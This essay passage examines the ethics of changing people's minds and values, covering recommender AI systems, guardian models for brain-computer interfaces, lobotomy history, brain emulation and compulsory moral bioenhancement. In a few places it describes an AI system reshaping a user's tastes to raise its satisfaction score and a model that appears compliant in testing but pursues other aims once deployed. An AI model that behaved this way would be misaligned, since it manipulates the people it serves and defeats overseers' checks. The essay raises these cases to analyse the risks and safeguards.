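Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that when a friend's preferences change, people help without first settling which preferences count. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a related argument that matching someone's preferences is a reasonable aim only for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how they want to trade cost against quality. A system that helps someone for years should instead meet the standards of a good assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards.

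A standard for the assistant's conduct has an advantage over all eight notions because it doesn't require adding up the person's satisfaction. A good doctor doesn't make her patients easier to please, even if they would thank her for it. The video service could adopt the same rule without working out whether 83 is really better than 60.

A system rewarded for satisfying its current instructions may try to get easier ones. To prevent this, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also suggest giving it preferences about how to carry out each set of instructions, but no preference between sets. The same design might work for a person's tastes. The system would try to please Tom as he is, but would have no preference between serving him and serving a Tom who liked quarrels. It would then have no reason to change him, but also no reason to avoid changing him by accident. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it is still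 unclear how to build such preferences at scale.

Ana's difficulty is that nobody has worked out the standards for altering a person's values. Negotiation might not produce good ones, because her father and brother would have a stake in the rules for carers, and both would find life easier if she were content to stay at home.

### Harm without bad intentions

A system with the right aims could still damage someone's values. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, compared human values with machine-learning systems, which often work well on inputs like their training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. An image classifier that recognizes thousands of animals may still fail on a picture that someone has altered almost invisibly to fool it. Dai saw no reason to think human values lack similar weaknesses.

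He thought even a well-meaning AI system could expose them in several ways. It could give people power faster than they could develop morally, or put them in situations so strange that their values led to essentially random judgments. It could offer pleasures that some part of their motivation couldn't resist, or produce moral arguments that were wrong but extremely convincing, perhaps because someone had sincerely asked for its help.

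The hardest of these accidents to avoid would come from searching for what a person most wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system considers 10,000 possible changes to Ana's mind and predicts how she would rate each one. She would judge 9,990 of them correctly, giving none more than 7 out of 10. The other 10 would ruin her life, but she would rate them 9 or higher because of quirks in her judgment. If a friend suggested one of the 10,000 at random, there would be a 1 in 1,000 chance that it was ruinous. A system that offered her the change she would rate highest would pick a ruinous one every time, even with no intent to harm her.

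People have defences that an image classifier lacks. They can stop and reason about a proposal that merely feels right, and they can distrust a clever argument whose conclusion horrifies them. These checks help, but reasoning and feeling can go wrong in the same direction, as when someone reasons towards what she already wants to believe. Ana wants to be free of her resentment, so her reasoning and her feelings might both favour a bad offer. The system could lower this risk by offering only changes that people have already tried in milder forms, instead of searching all possible changes for the one she would like best.

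Dai also worried about deliberate attempts to change people's values. He thought attacking would be easier than defending, because an attacker can check whether the target has adopted the intended values, while a defender has to tell manipulation from useful discussion. If he is right, Ana could expect less from any protection.

### Fiduciary duties for brain technology

A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or doctor, must put another party's interests ahead of its own within a defined role. The law imposes such duties where one party has power that the other can't easily monitor. In *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) want to extend them to AI systems that read brain signals and act on them. Unlike a person typing, who can see whether the computer got a word wrong, someone using a brain-computer interface may not know how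 the system read her signals, and it may act on them within milliseconds.

They propose three duties. Loyalty means avoiding conflicts of interest and telling the user about anything that might affect how the system serves her. Care covers testing, continued monitoring and supporting her ability to make her own decisions. Confidentiality limits who may see her brain data. Together these duties cover much of what Ana needs to ask about competence, honesty and aims.

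Bhattacharjee and colleagues would build the duties into the technology as well as the law. One AI model would interpret the brain signals and propose actions, and a separate "guardian model" would check each proposal against the duties and block any that broke them. In their example, a paralysed person moves a robotic arm by thought. Her brain prepares a movement slightly before she is aware of intending it, so a system scored on speed might learn to move the arm before she had decided. The guardian model would allow the early signals to make the arm more responsive once she intended to move, but not to start the movement.

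Such a system could also protect people too much. If Ana wanted to share her recordings with a researcher whom the guardian distrusted, a refusal would take away a decision that was hers. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the system warn her, pause if she seems confused or under pressure, and go ahead once she shows that she understands. That works for sharing data, but it protects her less when the system proposing a change to her mind also judges whether she has understood it.

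The duty of loyalty has a more basic gap. It forbids a company to benefit itself by harming the customer's interests, so it would stop the video service from changing Tom's tastes to sell more advertising. But if the service gained nothing and simply pursued Tom's satisfaction, it could claim to be acting in his interest, because a satisfaction score of 83 is higher than 60 when each week is judged by the tastes he has that week. A lawyer doesn't face this problem because she can't rewrite her client's interests while serving them. A fiduciary that can do so needs a further rule, such as not changing a value unless the person has asked for that particular change.

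### Checks from outside

Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't expect a company's own safeguards to be enough. Developers set a guardian model's limits, and financial pressure may lead them to loosen those limits. A model can also learn to appear compliant during testing but pursue something else once it is in use. Ana would therefore want someone outside the company to examine the offer.

She could hire an adviser, human or AI, who gains nothing from her answer. This helps more if the adviser and the system make different mistakes. Suppose the system's own checks miss 10 percent of harmful offers, and so does the adviser. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 percent of harmful offers will get past both. If the adviser is an AI model that learned from the same data and misses exactly the same offers, 10 percent will still get through. Machine-learning researchers have found that an image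 altered to fool one classifier often fools others with a different design, so even an AI model from another company may share some of the system's mistakes.

A human adviser would make different mistakes. She would be outmatched in an argument with the system, but she doesn't have to win one. She can ask who profits, whether a temporary version exists, and why Ana shouldn't hire a carer first. If the answers are poor, she can advise Ana to refuse, however good the system's case sounds.

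Another safeguard is to separate the party that proposes a change from any party that benefits from it. The doctors who asked for John Doe's consent also needed him for their study. For brain data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues discuss data trusts, in which an independent body holds the recordings and owes its duties to the people recorded. A company can use the recordings only on terms that serve those people.

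Tom's case suggests that separating the money wouldn't be enough, because the system changed him for the sake of a score. Whoever trained Ana's system would therefore have to avoid rewarding it for her acceptance or her contentment afterwards. The system would then learn less from its results, which might make it less competent. A separate body could collect the results and correct serious faults, so that the system never learned simply to produce people who approved of it.

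Inspectors could test some of this directly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend oversight boards with expertise in neuroscience and AI, standard test scenarios, and monitoring for gradual drift. In Tom's case, inspectors should compare his tastes with a baseline in which the system does nothing, which is how Carroll and colleagues define influence. If they looked only at his ratings, they would see a rise from 2 to 9 and might conclude that the service had done well. For a video service, inspectors could switch the system off for randomly chosen customers and compare how their tastes changed with how other customers' tastes changed. A similar test would be much harder for Ana, because there is only one of her and nobody can observe how her life would have gone if she had refused.

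### When the maker disappears

Someone with an altered mind may need help for more than thirty years, and even a competent, honest company with good aims can go bankrupt in that time. If a company has a 5 percent chance of failing each year, it has about a 40 percent chance of failing within ten years and 79 percent within thirty.

An Australian woman with epilepsy was left in this position after an early trial of a device that predicted seizures. According to BBVA OpenMind, electrodes on the surface of her brain detected activity linked to a coming seizure and alerted a handheld unit, so that she could take medication or find a safe place. In *Embodiment and Estrangement*, an interview study of the trial's participants, a patient who appears to be the same woman recalled that the device was "like an alien at first". Later, she said, "it became me". She felt more confident and capable, and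 she could make decisions without worrying about what might happen. Another participant's experience was at the opposite extreme.

The company collapsed, and she lost the implant. Bhattacharjee and colleagues quote her as saying that removing it was "taking away a part of me". Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, draw on interviews with her over six years. They describe lasting trauma, which they link to losing the abilities the device gave her, and know of no earlier clinical report of this kind of harm. They also say the removal may have violated her rights. The Star-Telegram, which gives her surname as Leggett, quotes their finding that the company dismissed her objections to it. Her case shows that a person can come to depend on a device for her sense of who she is, though a single case based on interviews can't show how common such harm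 is.

Consent at the start of a trial could hardly have dealt with this. A patient can understand that the device may have to be removed, but while it is still a foreign object to her, she can't know what it would be like to lose it after it has become part of her. Similarly, the person in Paul's example who is deciding whether to become a vampire can't know what she is choosing. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, a review of research on removing such devices, found growing recognition that existing legal frameworks may also be inadequate to the risks. *A Moratorium on Implantable Non-Medical Neurotech* asks whether manufacturers should keep property rights in a device once it has become part of someone's body.

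A right of reversal is usually meant to protect people who regret a change, but Leggett was harmed when others reversed a change she wanted to keep. The right would therefore have to let the person decide, including by refusing reversal. It would still protect Ana's present values poorly, since an altered Ana might never ask to have them back. Whether she chose to keep the change or reverse it, she would need someone with the skill, parts and money to carry out her decision.

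A company could provide for some of this before it altered anyone. It could pay the cost of long-term care into a fund that its creditors can't touch, require any buyer of the business to take over its patients, and deposit its designs with a hospital that could maintain the devices. A company that can't afford these arrangements shouldn't offer lasting changes to people's minds. Suppose Ana's contentment depended on regular adjustments and the company failed in the third year. Her resentment might return after she had told her old employer that she wasn't coming back. If the change needed no upkeep, she would stay content, but there might be nobody left who could correct a fault in it.

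## Altering a mind before it is understood

If a party alters someone's mind before anyone knows what the change will do, it can't adequately disclose the effects, and the person is agreeing to a guess. If nobody has recorded how the mind worked beforehand, nobody can measure what the change took away. Correcting a fault in the altered mind would require knowing both what the change did and what the mind was like before. Later research can reveal the effects, though too late for the first patients, but it can't recover a baseline that nobody recorded. Lobotomy, an operation that treated mental illness by cutting connections in the brain, had both problems.

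### Moniz's first twenty patients

EBSCO's *Egas Moniz Develops the Prefrontal Lobotomy* dates the first operation, in Lisbon, to 12 November 1935. The patient was a 63-year-old woman with a long history of mental illness. The surgeon, Pedro Almeida Lima, drilled two holes in her skull and injected alcohol to destroy nerve fibres in her frontal lobes. Egas Moniz, a distinguished neurologist, had devised the procedure. By February the two men had treated twenty people, ten with alcohol and ten by cutting the fibres. Moniz reported them all as one group, judging a third greatly improved, a third slightly improved and a third unchanged. None had died.

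Moniz had prepared far more carefully for his earlier invention, a way of X-raying the brain's blood vessels, which he spent three years testing on animals, corpses and patients. Kotowicz (2005), in *Gottlieb Burckhardt and Egas Moniz*, found that Moniz's only preparation for the brain operations was what Moniz called two years of "solitary meditation". Fourteen of the twenty patients left his clinic within about eleven days, and he took no part in any follow-up. Eleven days is long enough to notice a death or a seizure, but a patient who is quiet after a week may be recovering from her illness, may still be weak from surgery, or may have lost much of her ability to feel anything.

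Egas Moniz believed that obsessive thoughts came from connections between nerve cells that had become fixed, and that cutting those connections would free the patient. But he also held that the cells would look normal, so no test available at the time could have shown that he was wrong. Kotowicz contrasts this with the Swiss psychiatrist Gottlieb Burckhardt, who removed pieces of cortex from six patients in 1888 and 1889. Burckhardt expected anatomists to find damage behind mental illness, and his approach lost its rationale when they didn't.

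A few months before the first operation, Moniz heard about a man who had lost his frontal lobes to tumour surgery. The man had kept his intellect, which impressed Moniz, but his emotions had flattened somewhat. So Moniz could have told his patients that they might feel less afterwards, but not how much less, how often this would happen or whether it would pass.

### From twenty patients to tens of thousands

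Other doctors doubted the theory but trusted the results. One early reviewer called the operation "demolishing surgery" and pointed out that any loss of tissue makes the whole organ work less well, yet he found the outcomes quite satisfying. In 1948 a congress on psychosurgery, Moniz's term for brain surgery to treat mental illness, drew delegates from 26 countries. Surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies in the United States, most in the decade after 1945.

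Jansson, in *Controversial Psychosurgery Resulted in a Nobel Prize*, explains that hospitals were so willing to use psychosurgery because they were filling up and had no effective treatment for schizophrenia. American mental institutions admitted 100,000 new patients in 1943 and discharged only 67,000. Before 1930, 18 percent of patients who spent fifteen unbroken years in hospital with manic depression had died of tuberculosis and other infections. But the early results gave little reason to choose schizophrenia as the main target. None of Moniz's first seven schizophrenic patients improved markedly, nor did any of the twelve schizophrenic patients among the first 80 people treated by his American followers, Walter Freeman and James Watts.

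By the end of the 1930s, doctors had noticed that lobotomy harmed patients' personalities. In 1948 the Swedish psychiatrist Gösta Rylander quoted a patient's mother as saying, "She is my daughter but yet a different person." A year later an American doctor wrote that his patients no longer suffered from their mental conflicts but seemed to have little capacity for any emotional experience, pleasant or not. Nurses described them as dull, docile and without initiative.

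Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine that year. The Nobel Prize website's page *Egas Moniz* gives the citation as "his discovery of the therapeutic value of leucotomy in certain psychoses". Leucotomy was his name for the operation. Patients' families later campaigned to have the prize revoked, but the Nobel Committee refused, according to *Godfather of the Lobotomy*.

The largest follow-up that Jansson cites covered 9,284 people who had a lobotomy in England and Wales between 1942 and 1954. Of these, 41 percent had recovered or greatly improved, 28 percent had improved slightly, 25 percent hadn't changed, 2 percent were worse and 4 percent had died. These figures are better than lobotomy's present reputation suggests, but they are hard to interpret, because a patient who no longer suffers can count as greatly improved even if she no longer enjoys anything.

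Jansson, a psychiatrist who belonged to the Nobel Assembly for two decades, thinks that Moniz deserved the prize and that indignation is out of place because doctors had no alternative. This is a fair defence of a doctor treating schizophrenia in 1945, but it is weaker for depression, since electroconvulsive therapy (ECT), which Jansson calls very effective, arrived in 1938. It also doesn't excuse the poor follow-up, because doctors should measure a treatment's results even when they have no other treatment. The first effective drug for schizophrenia, chlorpromazine, appeared in 1952. A patient operated on in 1949 might still take it, but it couldn't restore the nerve fibres the surgeon had cut.

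### What investigators found in the 1970s

Lobotomy declined, but surgeons kept performing smaller and more precise operations. After a public outcry that included the *Kaimowitz* case, Congress asked a National Commission to study these operations. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare published the commission's report in *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977).

Forty years after Moniz, the published evidence was still poor. The psychologist Elliot Valenstein reviewed 152 articles on the results of psychosurgery for the Commission, and more than half contained no objective test. Of the 70 that included one, 16 reported only an IQ test, on which a listless patient might easily do well. Forty-one percent of the American articles received the worst score on a six-point scale of scientific quality. At most about a quarter of the American surgeons who did these operations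 published their results.

The Commission also paid two teams to examine 61 patients of four surgeons. More than half had improved significantly, and the teams found no serious neurological or psychological damage that they could attribute to surgery. Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack's team examined 27 patients, of whom 14 had very good outcomes and seven improved moderately. Hans-Lukas Teuber's team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology examined the other 34. Eleven of them had surgery for persistent pain, and nine of those got complete or nearly complete relief.

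The Commission decided against a ban. It recommended that surgeons operate only after a review board had checked their competence, the choice of patient, the patient's consent and the plans for testing before and after surgery. Annas, in *Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, was surprised that a body meant to protect research subjects should promote such an experimental procedure. He argued that it could do so only by counting the much less controversial operations for pain as psychosurgery. That objection partly applies to Teuber's results, since pain patients did especially well and the outcomes for many of the others were mixed. It applies less to the other team's results, because most of those patients had depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder.

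The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare replied in its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978). It promised to ban psychosurgery on children, prisoners and people who couldn't consent, but only in programmes that it supported, and it had no clear power over anyone else. Almost all psychosurgery took place in private practice, yet only research could show whether it was safe. A private surgeon could therefore operate for decades without producing the knowledge that the next patient needed to consent.

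### Why evolution has not already made the change

One way to find hidden costs in advance is to ask what the thing to be altered is for. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, develop this question into a test for enhancements, by which they mean changes that improve some function beyond its healthy state or add a new capacity. If the change really would be an improvement, why haven't people already evolved to be that way? They accept three sorts of answer:

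- Circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its energy. More mental energy could have been a dangerous luxury for a hunter-gatherer, but people with plenty of food could afford the calories.
- People want something that evolution didn't favour. Contraception defeats the purpose of sex as far as evolution is concerned, but it suits many couples very well.
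- Evolution lacked the means. A mediocre engineer with the right tool can sometimes do what natural selection had no way of doing.

If none of these answers applies to a proposed change, Bostrom and Sandberg would suspect a large hidden drawback. For a drug that lets people sleep less, the answer is only partial. Saving energy matters less than it once did, but sleep has other functions that scientists understand poorly, and the drug might interfere with those. Even when there is a good answer, a particular drug may be unsafe because of side effects unrelated to the trait it targets. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning that attempts to enhance poorly understood complex systems often backfire.

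The test was not designed for treating illness, where doctors can try to find the fault and repair it. But Moniz couldn't identify a fault, so he would have been wise to ask what the fibres did before he cut them.

The offer to Ana is harder to assess with this test. Perhaps people evolved to resent one-sided arrangements because those who didn't were easy to exploit. If so, removing Ana's resentment might also make her slower to notice when her brother, or anyone else, takes advantage of her. The system could reply that evolution favoured reproduction and Ana would rather be happy, which might be a good answer by her present values. But the test assumes that the people proposing an improvement have a fixed idea of what is better, and accepting the offer would change Ana's idea of it.

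### Losing the baseline

Moniz published photographs of some patients, including before-and-after pictures of a few. He said he attached little importance to them. The photographs might show that a patient looked calmer, but not what the patient had cared about.

The Commission's investigators had a similar difficulty. Mirsky and Orzack's team first met its 27 patients after surgery and had to rely on their doctors' records. It therefore compared the patients with eight similar people who hadn't had an operation. Such a comparison can show whether surgery makes people worse at some task on average, but not whether a particular woman used to love arguing about politics and has stopped.

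Teuber was able to examine 18 of his 34 patients before their operations, but even then their minds were not in their original state. They had been ill for years, and many had received ECT. Those who had undergone more than 50 ECT treatments had severe memory problems, although Teuber didn't conclude that the treatments had caused them. In each of the two studies, ten patients had more than one brain operation, so a test just before the second would measure a brain that surgery had already changed.

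In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider imagines someone who adds a chip to improve her memory, another years later to connect herself to the Internet, and then one enhancement after another. Schneider asks at what point she would stop being the same person. As with Gandhi's pills, small changes can add up, so engineers would need to compare her with the first record every time.

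Even with a good record, somebody has to decide whether a difference is a loss. The 14 patients with very good outcomes were enthusiastic about their operations and would have had them again. They may well have been right, since severe depression is terrible. But the approval problem applies to them too, because surgery had changed their emotional responses. Both teams sensibly also interviewed relatives or close friends, who haven't had the operation and can remember the patient as she was. Relatives can be biased, though. Ana's brother, for example, would have his own reasons for thinking that contentment suited her.

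### Trial periods

A person can usually avoid these problems by trying the change for a while if it affects only an ability. Suppose the system offered Ana a better memory for a month. She could test it on shopping lists and old phone numbers, and notice whether she slept badly or kept reliving arguments. She would judge the result by the same concerns she had before. If remembering every slight made her miserable, she would want to go back, and having a better memory would give her no reason to hide that from herself.

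Ana could try living without her wish for a working life for a month, but if the altered Ana decided whether to restore the wish, she would have no reason to want it back. Even if the change wore off by itself, the wish would have to return fully. A month might also be too short, since contentment could appear in the first week and apathy in the second year. Moniz, too, judged his results soon after surgery, and by then nobody could undo a bad one.

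A change can also have consequences that remain after it is reversed in the brain. If Ana turned down a job during her month of contentment, restoring her ambition would not get her the job back. Even a method that destroys nothing can have lasting effects in the brain. The Commission noted that long drug treatment and ECT, as well as surgery, might have irreversible effects. A party that calls its method reversible should therefore say who has returned to their baseline, after how long, and how anyone checked.

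### What waiting is worth

If Ana can't safely try a permanent change, she can wait until someone knows more about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that by her present values the change has a 0.7 probability of being worth +10 to her and a 0.3 probability of being worth −10. The expected value of accepting now is 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4.

Suppose instead that she waits while researchers find out whether the change is good or bad. If it is bad, she refuses it and ends up at 0. If it is good, she accepts it, having lost *d* through the delay. Waiting is worth 0.7(10 − *d*), which is more than 4 whenever *d* is below about 4.3. A larger possible harm justifies a longer wait. If the bad outcome were −20, accepting now would be worth only 1, and waiting would be better for any *d* below about 8.6.

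The cost of delay is what separates a healthy person from one in agony. A healthy woman who would like to be a little happier might lose 1 by waiting. A man in constant pain that nothing relieves might lose 5, because every month without a treatment that works is a month of pain. For both of them, accepting now is worth 4. The value of waiting depends on what happens in the meantime:

| While they wait | Healthy woman (*d* = 1) | Man in agony (*d* = 5) |
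|---|---|---|
| Researchers learn for certain whether the change is good | 6.3 | 3.5 |
| Researchers would detect a bad change two times out of three | 5.3 | 2.5 |
| Nobody learns anything, and they accept later anyway | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Researchers learn for certain, and a better treatment may appear | 7.5 | 4.7 |

The healthy woman should wait if anyone is doing useful research. The man should usually accept now, except in the last row, which assumes that if the change turns out to be bad, there is a 50% chance of another treatment that is still worth 8 to him after the delay. For some patients in 1949, chlorpromazine was that treatment. Nobody could have predicted it, and some patients would have died in hospital before it came. But a surgeon who says there is no alternative can only mean that there is none yet, and a permanent operation may stop a patient from benefiting fully from a later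 treatment.

The third row describes much of the history of psychosurgery. Waiting is useless if surgeons keep operating without measuring what happens.

Being able to undo a change can be better than waiting to understand it. If the healthy woman could try the change at once and undo a bad one with a total loss of 1, trying it would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 1, or 6.7, slightly more than waiting for certain knowledge. This calculation works when the change affects an ability. If the change made her satisfied with whatever it did to her, she would keep even a bad one, and trying it would be worth 4 again.

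Someone must also go first, or the researchers will have nothing to study. It makes sense for the first volunteers to be people like the man in agony, who have good reason to accept now, as long as doctors examine them thoroughly before and after. But they may also be the least able to refuse. The Commission wanted surgeons to avoid using a procedure on patients in institutions until it had helped people outside them. Teuber also warned that the same operation might affect a healthy brain differently, so results from sick volunteers may not apply to healthy people.

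### Recording the mind first

The system could record Ana's brain in detail before changing anything, though it would need her consent for that too. Investigators could then compare her brain before and after the change instead of relying on her memory of what she used to be like. If they learned years later which patterns mattered, they could look for them in the recording, although software that finds more in old recordings also endangers her privacy. The recording might even guide a repair, if anyone could write a pattern back into a brain.

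A recording doesn't show in advance what the change will do, so it does nothing to solve the problem of disclosure. It also doesn't show whether a difference is a loss. While she still has her present values, Ana could help with that by writing down what she would count as a loss. She might list no longer ringing her old colleagues, or not minding when her brother misses his turn for the third time. Someone with no stake in her contentment could check the list after a year. This would take little effort, and it would record what she valued, which neither a scan nor an IQ test measures directly.

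A detailed enough record would also need strong protection, particularly if someone could use it to run a working copy of her. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) consider how secure the computers that run such copies could be. They tentatively favour developing the technology openly, but acknowledge that openness may be more dangerous if computers can't be made secure.

### Testing the change on a copy

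If a record could become a working copy, the system might test the change on the copy first. This idea comes from whole brain emulation, which *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes as copying the function of a nervous system into software. *Can software suffer?* (Cision, 2014) quotes Sandberg's account of the basic method, which starts with scanning a particular brain in detail. Nobody can emulate a human brain this way.

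If Ana's mind were copied and the copy altered, she could watch it for a simulated year, compare it with herself, and judge it by her own unaltered values while she could still refuse the change. Neither waiting nor recording would let her do this.

It is less clear whether running the test is permissible. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* predicts that scientists will emulate animals before people, and some hope that virtual animals could replace real ones in laboratories. Sandberg considers the moral status of such animals uncertain and proposes judging their treatment by analogy with the originals, so if it is cruel to pinch a mouse's tail, it is also cruel to pinch the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. By the same reasoning, if an experiment would wrong Ana, we have reason to worry about doing it to her copy.

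Software may feel nothing, in which case the test would wrong nobody, but that would be convenient for the experimenters to assume. The copy would be useful only if it responded to the change as Ana would and said what she would say about it. The more closely it resembled her, the more the experimenters would learn about her, and the stronger the case would be that the copy deserved similar protection. *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* is about artificial minds with human-like reasoning and a human-like capacity for joy and suffering. If emulation preserves feeling as well as behaviour, a faithful copy of Ana would be one of them.

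Ana's consent might not be enough. The copy would remember agreeing to the experiment, but Ana agreed knowing that she could walk away and that the copy would be the one altered. The copy might withdraw its consent as soon as it realized this, and *The Nuremberg Code* would let a human subject in that position stop. If the experimenters went ahead anyway, they would do to the copy what the test was meant to help them avoid doing to Ana.

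They would also have to decide what to do with the copy afterwards. If the change went well, the copy would be a contented person who might want to go on living, and deleting it could be a kind of killing. If the change went badly, restoring the copy's old values might mean altering a mind that now objected. Finding a safe change might take hundreds of attempts. Inverse's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One* quotes Sandberg as saying, "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses."

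Experimenters could learn some things from less complete models. For example, a simulation of a single circuit might show that a change would cause seizures, which affected about one in ten lobotomy patients. It would be hard to argue that such a simulation was a person, but it would not show whether Ana would still miss her work.

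## Altering a mind without consent

Consent isn't always necessary, even for surgery on the brain. If a car knocked Ana down and she reached hospital unconscious, a surgeon could open her skull without her consent. In *Schloendorff*, Judge Cardozo made an exception to the right over one's own body for emergencies in which the patient is unconscious and the operation can't wait.

### When nobody can ask the person

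The emergency exception applies because Ana can't answer, delay would endanger her, and nobody has reason to think she would refuse. It covers only treatment that can't wait. A surgeon who relieved the pressure on her brain and also removed her resentment would need another justification for the second act.

Some patients can't make decisions for months, or ever again, so somebody else has to decide for them. If the patient left no valid advance directive, doctors and courts use two main standards: substituted judgment, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and best interests, which means choosing what would be best for her. These can conflict, for example if an operation would give a woman with severe dementia another year, but she always said she would hate to live that way. Her daughter might refuse it by the first standard, while a doctor might recommend it by the second.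 In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests but requires whoever decides to consider the patient's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. They must also consider whether the patient is likely to regain capacity, since the decision might wait until then.

Psychiatrists sometimes alter the minds of people who are awake and object. Under the Mental Health Act 1983, doctors in England may give a detained patient medication for a mental disorder against her will, but they normally need both her consent and independent approval before an operation that destroys brain tissue. The law therefore gives doctors less power to override a patient when the change is permanent.

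Forced medication is easiest to defend when it restores something the patient has lost. If a woman has come to believe that her neighbours are poisoning her, her doctors can learn from her family what she cared about before she fell ill. Because the doctors didn't choose those concerns, they can judge the treatment against them. They would have no such independent standard for giving her a concern she had never had.

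### "She would agree if she were wiser"

The AI system might say that Ana would accept its offer if she were wiser, and that this is as good as her agreement. Doctors seem to reason in a similar way about an unconscious patient, but they imagine her awake with the same values. Here are some other claims the system could make:

- Ana would agree if she knew how long her father has to live.
- Ana would agree if she could reason as well as the system does.
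- Ana would agree if she cared less about having a career.

If the first claim is true, the system can give Ana the information and ask her. Only the system can test the second. The third is circular, because the procedure itself would make her care less about a career. A party that wants to make the change can move down this list until it reaches a version of Ana who says yes, then treat that version as the wise one.

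Ronald Dworkin, writing on another subject, remarked that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. An imagined agreement can give a reason for doing something, such as evidence that it would serve the person's values, but the person still hasn't authorized it. When Ana is awake and able to decide, a belief that she would agree if she were wiser is a reason to keep talking to her, but it doesn't entitle the system to go ahead after she refuses.

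Some philosophers try to base the justification more closely on the person's own outlook. Sirgiovanni and Garasic (2020), in *The moral bioenhancement of psychopaths*, discuss an argument by Baccarini and Malatesti for treating psychopaths by force. It relies on Gerald Gaus's idea of open justification, under which a demand on someone must be justified in light of his own beliefs and preferences. A psychopath who exploits trusting people, for example, does badly among other psychopaths, so he has a reason to want the others treated. He has much less reason to want treatment himself, since he would do best as the only psychopath left. We could tell him that it is unfair to exempt himself, but he may not care about fairness. The argument might show that a rule requiring treatment for all psychopaths treats him fairly, but not that he has agreed to it.

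### Enhancement to prevent catastrophe

A government that quarantines someone with a dangerous infection doesn't claim that he secretly agrees. It says that other people need protection. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu used similar reasoning about moral bioenhancement, which means improving people's moral dispositions by biological means, for instance with a drug that increases empathy. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument, which comes to this:

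1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress makes it increasingly possible for a few people, or even one, to harm millions. Drugs or other methods that made people cleverer would speed this up.
3. In a population as large as humanity, a few people will want to do it unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Enhancement on that scale isn't possible now and probably won't be soon.
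5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse until effective moral enhancement is available.

Persson and Savulescu concluded that if safe moral enhancements are ever developed, there are strong reasons to make them compulsory. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* explains that they wanted to include everyone because the people most likely to cause a catastrophe are the least likely to volunteer. It adds that Persson and Savulescu have moved away from this position in more recent work.

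John Harris, a British bioethicist, rejects the first step of Persson and Savulescu's argument. They had pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and that hardly anyone could save 32 lives so quickly. Harris cites a passenger who overpowered a man trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit in 2009, probably saving all 290 people on board. But the passenger could save them only because somebody else had put them in danger, and he had to be on the right plane, whereas an attacker can choose his moment. Vaccination is a better example for Harris's case, since a vaccination campaign ended smallpox, which had killed an estimated 300 to 500 million people.

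Harris's stronger objection to the remedy is that catastrophes can also come from accidents, asteroids, new diseases and incompetence, none of which depends on wickedness. He would rather make people cleverer, so that they can find defences sooner, than hold back science while waiting for a moral drug that may never arrive. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), Persson and Savulescu reply that traditional moral education is probably not enough to prevent disaster, and that cognitive enhancement can't replace moral enhancement.

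The argument also requires a treatment that reaches almost everybody. Suppose that one person in a million would destroy civilization if he could, which makes 8,000 people in a population of 8 billion, and that each has an independent 1 percent chance of succeeding within a century. The invented figures give these results if the treatment always works on those it reaches:

| Share of dangerous people whom the programme misses | Dangerous people left | Chance of catastrophe within the century |
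|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 400 | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 80 | 55 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 8 | 8 percent |

A programme that missed one dangerous person in twenty would do almost no good, although it would have altered billions of harmless people.

It is also unclear what the drug should do. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* warns that greater empathy may improve people's behaviour towards their own group and make them retaliate more harshly against outsiders. That would be dangerous in a programme meant to prevent mass killing. According to *Psychedelics as moral bioenhancers*, some philosophers doubt that anyone can define moral improvement, since people disagree about right and wrong. A state could enforce a law against murder without settling most of those disagreements, but it would have to take a position on many of them before altering everyone's moral dispositions.

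### The God Machine and the freedom to do wrong

In *Moral Enhancement, Freedom and the God Machine*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) imagine a more precise method, in which a computer called the God Machine monitors everyone's thoughts and predicts their decisions. It intervenes only when someone is about to do something atrocious, so it doesn't stop ordinary lying and cheating. When a man is about to commit murder, it changes his intention, and he thinks he has changed his own mind.

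Harris had already objected that moral enhancement could take away the freedom to do wrong. He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God says he made man "Sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". Harris argues that good conduct has to be a choice, so there is no virtue in doing what one must. He would not wish to sacrifice freedom for survival, although he admits that he might lack the courage to make that choice.

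Savulescu and Persson answer that people aren't free to commit serious crimes even now, because the law forbids and punishes them. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* quotes them as saying that the absence of victims would outweigh any loss of freedom. In the same review, the philosopher David DeGrazia similarly warns against exaggerating the value of freedom and says that moral behaviour matters however free it is. This is a good reply to Harris's appeal to virtue, because few people would let a murder go ahead to give the murderer a chance to resist temptation.

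The comparison with the law is weaker because people can break a law, and sometimes they should, as people did when they hid escaped slaves. If the God Machine's designers had classed hiding them as a serious crime, nobody could have done it, and anyone about to try would have believed they had decided against it themselves.

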